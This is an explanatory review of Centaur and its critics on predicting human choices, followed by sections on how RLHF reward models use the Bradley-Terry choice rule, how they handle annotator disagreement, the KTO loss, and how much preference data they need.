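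Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. On familiar experiments, size hardly mattered. A model with 600 million parameters matched Centaur once they gave it larger added matrices. More data of the same kind did not help much either. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on a sixteenth of Psych-101, about 670,000 choices, and then doubled the data four times, which improved its score by only 0.046 in total. Even with the smallest share, it scored about 0.56 on the 38 sets of test data, compared with 0.69 for the cognitive models (lower is better). For a learner that starts from a language model, the crossover point on these tasks is thus below 670,000 choices, or about 4,200 per experiment.

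Size mattered much more on 18 new experiments. Eight of the models that had scored nearly the same on Psych-101 now ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, with Centaur at 0.82. Only three of the 14 models beat the 0.87 scored by a 14-billion-parameter language model with no training on human choices. Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more than additional participants, although they did not vary the number of experiments. Andrews and colleagues' results with lotteries are consistent with this.

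### What the cognitive models had to work with

The size of Centaur's lead depends on how good the competing models were. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) give the formulas for those models in *Centaur*, the preprint of the same study. For choices13k and the 2018 competition data, the competitor is a version of prospect theory that receives only the prizes and probabilities. It has no term for the person's last choice or for what the options have paid so far, although most of these problems came with feedback. It also replaces prospect theory's curved weighting function with a straight line. It scored 0.66 on both datasets, barely better than always answering 50%. Neither BEAST nor any of its hybrids was among the 14 competing models.

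In tasks like these, a person's last choice is a strong predictor of their next one. The students in the 2015 competition repeated their last choice more than 80% of the time, so a rule that ignored the lotteries and predicted repetition at that rate would score about 0.45. If people behaved similarly in the 2018 data, that rule would have closed about two thirds of the gap between prospect theory's 0.66 and Centaur's 0.34.

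The cognitive models also used the same parameters for everybody. Suppose half of the participants always take $10 today over $15 next month, and the other half always wait. A formula with a single level of patience has to predict about 50% for everyone, which scores 0.69. Centaur receives each person's first few answers and can predict the rest almost perfectly. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that sharing parameters across people puts traditional models at a disadvantage, because researchers typically fit them to one person's choices and test them on that person's other choices.

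The comparison is fairer for bandit tasks, where most of the competitors are versions of the *Rescorla-Wagner model*. In this model, people keep an estimate V of what each option pays and move it part of the way towards each new reward r:

new V = old V + α(r − old V)

With α = 0.3, an estimate of 50 points rises to 56 after a reward of 70. The probability of choosing an option then depends on its V, whether the person chose it last time, and how often they have chosen it so far. This model does use past choices, but still with the same parameters for everyone.

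Oh and Gobet calculate how far each model gets from random guessing towards perfect prediction. This measure is like completeness but doesn't account for the noise ceiling. The table uses Centaur's published scores.

| Kind of task | Centaur | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 56% | 27% |
| Bandits | 46% | 39% |
| Multi-step planning | 32% | 11% |
| Memory | 58% | 36% |
| Learning categories and cues | 30% | 11% |

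Centaur leads by 29 percentage points in decision-making, where few of the competing models use past choices, and by seven in bandit tasks, where many do. But access to past choices cannot fully explain this lead, because Centaur still wins by 0.50 to 0.60 in the two-step task, where the cognitive model includes a tendency to repeat the last first-stage choice.

Binz and colleagues checked this more directly on two tasks, choices13k and an experiment on choosing between money now and more money later. With the full session as input, Centaur predicted better than the estimated noise ceiling, which was possible because the ceiling treated each answer as unrelated to the person's other answers. When the researchers gave Centaur each problem separately, it only matched the cognitive models and achieved about half of what the ceiling allowed.

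Even that test was easy in one respect, because the researchers held out people rather than problems. Centaur had almost certainly trained on other people's answers to the same choices13k problems, whereas the competitions and Peterson and colleagues' study tested models on new problems. These results therefore don't show that Centaur would predict how people respond to a new lottery better than a good structured model would. Its strength is predicting what a person will do next after observing that person for a while.

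### Taking the task out of the text

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) traces much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models to patterns in the sequence of choices. In one task, people estimate the level of a hormone from the levels of two others. Xie and Zhu deleted the two readings and the feedback, which left little more than a list of past estimates, and Centaur still predicted the next estimate better than the cognitive model did. In other tasks, they kept the problem but deleted the earlier choices, and Centaur predicted worse than the cognitive models.

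In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. In separate tests, they removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer J, and deleted everything except the choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models in all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and in two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

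The false instruction is weak evidence for that conclusion. Centaur is meant to predict what participants did, and nobody told the participants to answer J. The rest of the text showed them pressing other keys too, so a good predictor should have ignored the instruction. Centaur also did significantly better with the full text than under any of the three changes, as Liu and Ding acknowledge, so it must use some of what they removed.

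Oh and Gobet ran similar tests on many more tasks and added a version that hides the content but keeps the layout. In this version, "90 points" becomes "some points". The table shows some of their results for Centaur. (They reran the model with newer software, so a few scores differ from the published ones.)

| Task | Full text | No instructions | Content hidden | Choices only | Cognitive model | Guessing |
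|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 competition lotteries | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| choices13k lotteries | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Planting trees | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Choosing between rated products | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Two-step task (2016 study) | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The first two rows support Xie and Zhu. On the competition problems, Centaur kept about four fifths of its lead over prospect theory even without any of the prizes, probabilities and results. On choices13k, it kept a little under half. Participants there made far fewer choices on each problem, so the previous choice was less often useful for predicting the next one.

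The third row covers one of Liu and Ding's four tasks, in which people learn which trees grow best in two gardens. With everything but the choices removed, Centaur did no better than guessing, but it still beat the cognitive model, which did much worse than guessing. Setting one of the cognitive model's parameters to zero could have produced a steady 50%, so something must have gone wrong in fitting the model or applying it to new people. Beating it is therefore little evidence of how well Centaur predicts choices.

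The fourth row is the clearest evidence against a pure shortcut. Participants chose between two products using expert ratings, and without the ratings Centaur's predictions went from nearly perfect to worse than guessing.

Across 27 experiments, Oh and Gobet measured how much of their smaller models' improvement over guessing survived each deletion:

retention = (guessing score − score after deletion) / (guessing score − score with full text)

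Average retention was 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 with the content hidden and −0.26 with only the choices. The paper concludes that past choices alone do not explain the models' accuracy. This is true for some tasks, but the average overstates it. In one learning task, Centaur's score worsened from 0.50 to 2.01 when only the choices remained, a retention of about −7. That result alone would lower an average over 27 tasks by about 0.25. Given only the choices, the smaller models predicted at least as well as guessing in 20 of the 27 experiments.

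A score worse than guessing shows that the model made confident mistakes on text unlike anything in its training data, but not how much information the deleted words contained. In several tasks, the models did better with less of the text, perhaps because they treated "some points" as a real result. Training a new model on the choices alone would give a cleaner measure and would probably make past choices look more useful than they do here.

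In their other test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials. This barely changed the models' predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, and where the order of the trials carries no information. It did change them in a task about waiting for money, where each offer depends on the previous answer. The models had evidently learned when order matters, which they could not have done by only copying recent choices.

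### Running Centaur as a participant

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating a realistic series of choices, because the model is given what the person actually did on every earlier trial. In a simulation, it is given its own earlier choices instead, so its errors can build up.

Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap without warning after 50 choices. A rule that predicts a person will repeat their last choice will be right most of the time, even about someone who adapts to the swap. But when the same rule is used to play the game, it repeats its own last choice, so it keeps choosing the old option after the swap.

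Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted choices in the game better than Llama did. But when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed its choice. Llama's play looked more like the expected pattern. The choices that both models predicted came from a simulated Rescorla-Wagner learner rather than from people, so this part of the study does not compare Centaur directly with human behaviour.

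The horizon task does allow that comparison. People explore more when they have six free choices left than when they have one, because they can use what they learn for longer. Centaur did not show this difference in Namazova and colleagues' simulations. Binz and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion from their own simulations of the task, in which Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The two teams measured different things, and a model can earn a realistic total without adjusting how much it explores to the number of choices left.

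The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. Participants have to discover whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and then notice when the rule changes. The structured model was better than Centaur at both predicting and simulating people's choices. Centaur kept following old rules, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people did.

Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people. These results are a reason for caution, because a simulated participant that does not show the effect an experiment is designed to measure would mislead the researcher.

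### Structured models that catch up

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, credit Centaur and Psych-101 with bringing data from many experiments into one format, but question whether predicting behaviour well explains how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that judging such a model requires carefully examining its training data. Oh and Gobet accept that such models explain nothing about how people choose. They recommend using the models to estimate the noise ceiling for familiar experiments and so find behaviour that existing theories miss.

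Binz and colleagues did this for the choices between rated products. Four experts, of whom the first was the most reliable and the last the least, had each given every product a 1 or a 0. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain people's choices. It suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not, the method that Agrawal and colleagues had used on the Moral Machine. In these cases, people had sided with a better expert against the majority. The researchers therefore blended the two rules:

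value = σ(x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25x₃ + 0.125x₄) + (1 − σ)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

Here x₁ to x₄ are the ratings, starting with the best expert's, and σ sets how much a person relies on the better experts. Suppose product A has a 1 from the first and fourth experts, and product B has a 1 from everyone except the first. B wins three to two if the 1s are simply counted, but A wins under the formula if σ is above 0.8.

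The researchers compared the models by the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for each parameter. Lower scores are better. The first formula scored 181.7, the blended one 71.7 and Centaur 72.5, so a formula that fits on one line did about as well as a model with 70 billion parameters. The blended formula had the advantage of parameters fitted to each person's choices, and it was scored on those same choices, so this was not a test on new data. But the result suggests that much of Centaur's lead in this task came from comparing it with a model that used a poorly chosen rule and the same parameters for everyone.

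Language models can also write the structured models. Oh and Gobet describe a 2025 study by Rmus and colleagues in which language models proposed cognitive models as short programs and revised them after seeing how well they fitted the data. In four areas, including learning and planning, the resulting models matched or outperformed both Centaur and the best models written by people.

In *Hybrid neural-cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Maria Eckstein and colleagues (2026) studied how people learn from rewards. They kept the outline of a standard model, in which rewards change internal values and those values guide choices, but replaced its fixed formulas one at a time with small neural networks. This showed which standard assumptions made predictions worse.

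The main problem was that a standard model compresses all past rewards for an option into one running estimate. If the estimate starts at 50 and α is 0.5, rewards of 80 and then 40 leave it at 52.5, and so do rewards of 40 and then 60. The model treats these two histories as identical, even though one option seems to be getting worse and the other better. Eckstein and colleagues found that people's choices depend on more of the past than such an estimate can hold. Their best hybrid had a separate, flexible memory, and it predicted choices about as well as an unconstrained network while keeping parts that researchers could examine one by one. The Rescorla-Wagner models that were compared with Centaur compress the past in much the same way, so some of Centaur's lead in bandit tasks may reflect a feature of human memory that those models leave out.

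## The model of human choice inside a reward model

Eckstein and colleagues kept the outline of a psychological model and let neural networks fill in its parts. Reward models similarly keep the Bradley-Terry rule from the theory of choice and leave everything else to a language model. The rule works well if the people judging the responses agree on a ranking and differ only through chance mistakes. If the judges belong to groups that want different things, most people may prefer another response to the one with the highest score, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't correct this.

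### From a comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers first train a language model on a large body of text and then on good answers written by people. Next they ask human annotators which of two answers to the same prompt is better, because comparing answers is often easier than writing an ideal one. They train a reward model on these comparisons. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

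One comparison in PRISM, a public dataset, begins with a question about who is president of South Africa. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the network turns the prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and the new layer computes a weighted sum of them. This sum is the score, r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry rule then turns the scores of two answers into a choice probability:

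P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the annotator preferred y₁, the loss for that comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

If the annotator's preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 73%, for a loss of 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce the average loss, and pairs ranked in the wrong order have a stronger effect on the scores.

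The model's predicted choices depend only on the gaps between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, a poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a piece of code that scores 2.

### A hybrid with the theory in a different place

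BEAST includes a theory of how people value each lottery, and BEAST-GB uses decision trees to correct BEAST's predictions. A reward model has a theory only of the last step, from values to choices. Ho and Griffiths describe theories of choice as constraints on the form of a predictive model, and by that standard a reward model has very few constraints.

Among the lottery models, Peterson and colleagues' value-based network is the most similar to the model of human choice inside a reward model. It predicted the choices in the choices13k dataset less accurately than a network that used both lotteries at once.

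The classic Bradley-Terry model has a separate parameter for each competitor, which works when competitors meet often. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of a public chatbot ranking in which 130 language models took part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in just one comparison, and the reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared. It can do so only because the language model represents similar answers in similar ways.

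### What the rule assumes

Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the rule. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator judges that value with some personal error, and the difference between the errors for two answers follows the same bell-shaped (logistic) distribution for every pair. The table shows what these assumptions imply and cases in which they would fail.

| Assumption | A case that would break it |
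|---|---|
| Each answer has one score | Beginners prefer a simple explanation and experts a technical one |
| Preferences are transitive | People prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| The other answer has no effect on the score | A reply seems long only beside a short one |
| Noise depends only on the score gap | Two proofs are harder to compare than two jokes, though the gap is the same |

The exact shape of the noise matters little. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the rule predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. With normally distributed errors, the prediction would be 91%.

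Guessing causes larger errors. In Thomas and colleagues' noise model of choices13k, more than a quarter of participants guessed, so no option could get more than 86% of the choices. If annotators behaved the same way, A might beat B 86% of the time, and B might beat C at the same rate. The reward model's choice rule would then predict that A beats C 97% of the time, although the true rate could not exceed 86%.

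The rule can't fit preferences that run in a circle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The rule predicts 70% for a comparison only if the winner's score is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher. But the three gaps, rA − rB, rB − rC and rC − rA, always add up to zero, so they can't all be 0.85.

If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers equal scores. This is because the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted total wins match its observed total, and each answer wins half of its comparisons overall, with 70% against one rival and 30% against the other. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, the same as for random guessing, while a lookup table of the three choice rates would have a loss of 0.611. The extra loss is bias, so collecting more comparisons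 would not remove it.

Some newer reward models don't score each answer separately. Instead, a language model reads both answers, writes a critique and picks the better one, so its judgment of one answer can depend on the other, as in Peterson and colleagues' most flexible network. Such a model could represent circular preferences. But with only two answers to choose from, it can also pick the better one by chance. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such models' critiques with ones written by people and found that 20% to 30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique.

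### Many annotators, one score

Circular preferences do not require anybody to be inconsistent. If a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, each answer beats the next two thirds of the time. (A 70% circle is a little too strong for this. At least a tenth of the annotators would have to give circular answers themselves.)

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a two-thirds circle to explain a wider problem. They split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from representing different answers as if they were the same, and the other from pooled preferences that no set of scores can fit. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but can increase the second, because separating answers can expose circular preferences among them. They found this pattern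 in simulated data and in people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

That last result probably reflects imperfect fitting rather than the circles themselves. Circles limit how much a more detailed representation can help. But if that representation keeps everything in the coarser one, the model can still assign the same scores as before, so with a perfect fit its total loss cannot rise.

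Pooling can also put answers in the wrong order when the preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and each pair appears equally often.

| Comparison | Annotators preferring the first | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B gets the highest score because it wins 70% of all its comparisons, while A wins 60%. If the developers had compared only A with B, A would have scored higher than B. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers included.

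Ranking options by their average share of wins is a voting method called the Borda count. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell show that standard preference learning amounts to a Borda count when people's choices depend on *hidden context*, which is information missing from the data, such as who the annotator is. Their example is a chatbot that advises students about college. Some of the students have low incomes and care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, which help such students pay.

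An invented example shows how the model can give too little weight to low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grants makes an answer worth 10 points more to the 20% of students with low incomes and 1 point less to the rest, who find it distracting. Suppose also that each student follows the Bradley-Terry rule exactly. The majority then chooses the answer that omits the grants 73% of the time, and the low-income students almost never do. That answer wins 58% of all comparisons and gets the higher score, although the answer that mentions the grants is worth 1.2 points more on average across students.

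One group's choices are nearly unanimous and the other's are not, which is evidence of how strongly each group feels. But a model can use this evidence only if the data include each annotator's group.

### Errors in the model of the person

Much of the theory about wrong models of people concerns demonstrations, in which a person shows a system what to do instead of comparing its outputs. The system infers the person's *reward function*, which assigns points to each step. The usual assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, which means that people choose better actions more often, following the same exponential formula as the Luce rule.

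Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the assumed model of human choice can cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions can vary continuously, they can construct, for any set of demonstrations, a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward function is very different from the inferred one. This person has to depart from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice.

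Under a further condition, the damage is limited:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

Roughly, the condition requires that the probability of an action change smoothly with the reward and have a single peak. If raising the reward for chocolate has already made someone choose vanilla less often, raising it further must not make them choose vanilla more often. The constant c measures how sharp the peak is. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that violate the condition, but the bound's prediction held in their experiments.

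In one experiment, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. They often crashed because they did not allow enough for gravity. The researchers estimated the pad's location from how people played, starting with a model that assumed near-perfect players and gradually mixing in a model trained to imitate the real ones. The error in the estimated location shrank as the assumed player became more realistic.

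Some errors in the assumed model of human choice affect the inferred reward more than others. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate show that reward inference is robust to many kinds of error if it assumes Boltzmann rationality, but to none if it assumes people always act optimally. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the inferred reward still ranks possible courses of action correctly when the model misjudges how noisy people's choices are. This robustness does not extend to people who take a worse action more often than a better one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate calculate exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the reward exceeds a chosen limit.

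For comparisons, the best evidence comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They studied people who compare short clips of a system's behaviour. The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have certain results,

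regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward the system could still collect from that point.

Suppose a robot five steps from its goal loses 1 point per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each clip 50% of the time. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the choice rule uses regret instead of total reward, it predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

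The standard model also cannot distinguish a penalty of 1 point per step from a bonus of 1 point per step in such data. Both clips have the same length, so adding 2 points to every step does not change the difference between their total rewards. But a robot that earns a bonus for every step can earn more by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, preferences based on regret are always enough to identify a reward function with the right optimal behaviour, while preferences based on total reward sometimes are not.

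They then asked people on Mechanical Turk to compare clips of a delivery vehicle moving around a grid. The regret model predicted these preferences better and led to better driving. If people do judge by regret, the standard method learns how much worse each action is than the best one, but treats this as a reward. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines this mistake.

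The distinction matters less for chatbots. Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree when both clips start in the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance. Two finished answers to one prompt meet these conditions. The problem could return when annotators compare AI agents' attempts partway through a long task, because those attempts have not run to the end.

### A loss based on prospect theory

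Another group of methods changes the choice model itself. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley-Terry rule, with a score that depends on how much more likely the language model has become to write an answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replace the rule with a value function based on prospect theory. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, and it needs only a label of good or bad for each answer:

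r = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

value = λ_D σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer, and λ_U σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one

loss = λ − value, where λ is λ_D or λ_U

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities of the answer under the new and original language models. The reference point z is an estimate of how far, overall, the new model has moved from the original, and β sets how quickly gains and losses level off. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the S-shaped function σ because prospect theory's power function made training unstable. They left out probability weighting, since annotators don't see the probabilities of different answers.

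They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on school mathematics and on a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

| Method | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO, good and bad answers weighted equally | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO with bad answers weighted twice as much | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| KTO with good answers weighted twice as much | 43.0% | 45.3% |

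The reference point helped, but loss aversion did not. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. They suggest that producing good answers matters more on most tests than avoiding bad ones, and that the reverse may hold for preventing toxic output. These tests measure the trained model's skills, so they are not evidence that prospect theory describes annotators better than Bradley-Terry does.

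KTO may also handle disagreement between annotators better than DPO. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one answer and 40% another, and β is 0.1. The best policy under DPO is still more likely to give the minority's answer if the original model was more than about 58 times as likely to write it as the majority's, since (0.6/0.4)^10 ≈ 58. The probabilities of two long answers can easily differ that much. KTO's updates shift probability towards the majority's answer.

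All these results come from the developers of KTO. *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to train models to be more factual and describes it as robust to unequal numbers of good and bad examples, but this does not test KTO against its rivals. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which methods with a separate reward model did better than direct methods, a family that includes DPO and KTO.

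### When a correct ranking is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that the exact choice rule matters less than it seems, because developers use a reward model to find better answers, not to forecast what share of people will prefer them. Any scores that rank the answers correctly will give the same best answer.

To test this, the researchers replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with a simpler one. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict, from each answer alone, whether it had won or lost its comparison, and used the classifier's confidence as the score. They compared the methods in over 12,000 training runs with six language models. For each prompt, they generated 500 answers, picked the highest-scoring one and checked its quality with a separate, trusted reward model.

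The classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley-Terry models. Bradley-Terry did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the error rates tested ran up to 38%. The trusted reward model had also supplied the labels, with errors that followed the Bradley-Terry rule. Models that used the correct choice rule therefore often did worse than classifiers that ignored it, which strongly supports the argument.

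But these simulated annotators all shared one ranking, so the experiments could not show what happens when groups disagree. In that case, the order itself can be wrong. In the grant example, the model ranks the less valuable answer first, and rescaling its scores would not correct the order. With real annotators, Sun and colleagues' conclusion holds to the extent that disagreements are mistakes rather than differences in what people want.

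Developers who use a reward model to pick the best of 500 answers need only the order of its scores. Training with a penalty for drifting from the original model also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, because the ideal policy weights each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. With a β of 0.5, a gap of 1 point multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by 7.4, and a gap of 2 points multiplies them by 55. If a reward model doubles every gap, developers can compensate by doubling β. If it exaggerates only some gaps, the trained model will favour some answers too strongly even if the ranking is perfect.

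When groups disagree, a better choice rule alone cannot settle which ranking is right, because the majority's favourite, the answer with the most wins and the answer with the highest average value may all differ. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every training loss for preferences implicitly selects a voting rule. Developers can change that rule. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make the scores follow majority preferences. This would put A first in the three-answer example, but in the grant example it would still put the answer without the information first, because most students prefer it.

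## How much preference data a reward model needs

A neural network needed a few thousand lottery problems before a head start from BEAST stopped helping it, and about 100,000 decisions to overtake the structured models of the Moral Machine. Neither number is a good guide for reward models, because they start from a language model that has already learned a great deal from text. A few thousand comparisons can therefore improve a reward model considerably. After that, careful labels help more than extra ones, and on questions of taste more data may not help. When the preferences belong to one person or a few experts, comparisons remain scarce, and researchers still add structure by hand.

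### Starting from a language model

The networks that did badly in the 2015 competition started with random weights and a dozen numbers per problem. A reward model processes an answer with a network that already represents much of the answer's meaning. The network computes a set of numbers, called features, from each answer. If developers leave the network unchanged, Liu and colleagues explain, training the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. The language models they list have between 768 and 12,288 features. Developers often adjust the whole network as well, but they start from the same features.

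Such a start can replace a lot of data, as it did when GPT-4o came close to BEAST-GB on numerical lotteries after fewer than 1,000 training problems. But it isn't always enough. Fine-tuned language models did not beat a small decision tree on kidney decisions.

Finding the crossover point, the amount of data at which a reward model overtakes a structured model, requires a structured model of the same preferences, and it is unclear what that would be. BEAST computes a choice rate from prizes and probabilities, but an essay has no such list of inputs. The closest substitute may be a crude rule such as "people prefer the longer answer", and reward models seem to start out with something like that rule.

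### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of three sizes on up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. With more training, accuracy on the longer-preferred pairs barely changed, while accuracy on the shorter-preferred pairs rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Most of the data therefore went into learning when voters prefer the shorter answer.

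They also tested the models on 12 datasets from other sources. The table shows whether more training pairs reduced the loss.

| Kind of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting flawed or off-topic answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Picking the correct answer in mathematics, coding and similar tasks | No | On some tests | Yes |
| Matching subjective preferences | No | No | No |

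Style explains part of the problem in the last row. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, but the labels for two of the three subjective tests, which came from chatbot users and a GPT-4 judge, still depended on them. After a statistical correction for style, the largest model did better than the middle one, but more training still did not help, and the researchers leave the reason open. Forum voters and chatbot users may want different things, which would be a response shift. The flat curves therefore don't rule out a benefit from more comparisons by the chatbot users themselves.

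The forum votes were more useful as preliminary training. The researchers fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter language model on three smaller preference datasets, with and without training it on the forum votes first. The table shows how accurately each version predicted chatbot users' votes and picked the correct computer program.

| Fine-tuning pairs | Users' votes, without → with forum training | Programs, without → with forum training |
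|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 64.8% → 66.7% | 70.5% → 78.8% |
| 100,000 | 65.1% → 66.9% | 75.0% → 79.5% |
| 800,000 | 68.1% → 68.9% | 82.3% → 82.4% |

Forum votes serve the same purpose here as BEAST's simulated choices did for Bourgin and colleagues' networks, and their benefit also shrinks as the amount of data grows. The three datasets also differ in their prompts and labels, so size is not the only cause. Without the forum votes, training on over 100 times as many pairs raised accuracy on users' votes by only 3.4 percentage points. Pretraining a reward model on a cognitive model's choices would require a cognitive model that accepts text as input. BEAST does not, and its labels for numerical lotteries did not help GPT-4o with lotteries described in words.

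### Better labels or more of them

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. People checked a small set of labels under a strict protocol. Language models then judged more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and reward models screened the rest. In a test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unscreened pairs did not improve the starting model, while adding screened pairs kept raising scores. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 screened pairs, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

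How people made their judgments mattered a lot. The researchers started from a model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 and added pairs that annotators had checked under three sets of conditions.

| What annotators had | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidance for judging it | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and the full protocol | 74.2 |

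Each condition used a different batch of pairs, and batches could differ by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may be due to chance, though the last is probably real. Screening by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

The starting language model matters too. With the same preference data, the average score was 70.9 for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, 79.3 for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion, and 85.8 for a Llama model with 8 billion. Switching from Qwen3 to Llama at the same size thus raised the score nearly as much as making the Qwen3 model thirteen times larger.

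Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much more data improves the answers that a reward model picks. A large reward model stood in for the annotators. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgments, used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers, and had the large model score the winners. The best improvement each small model could deliver followed

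gain = a + b√(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. The reasoning behind the formula is that M comparisons can reveal at most about the best of 2M answers, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

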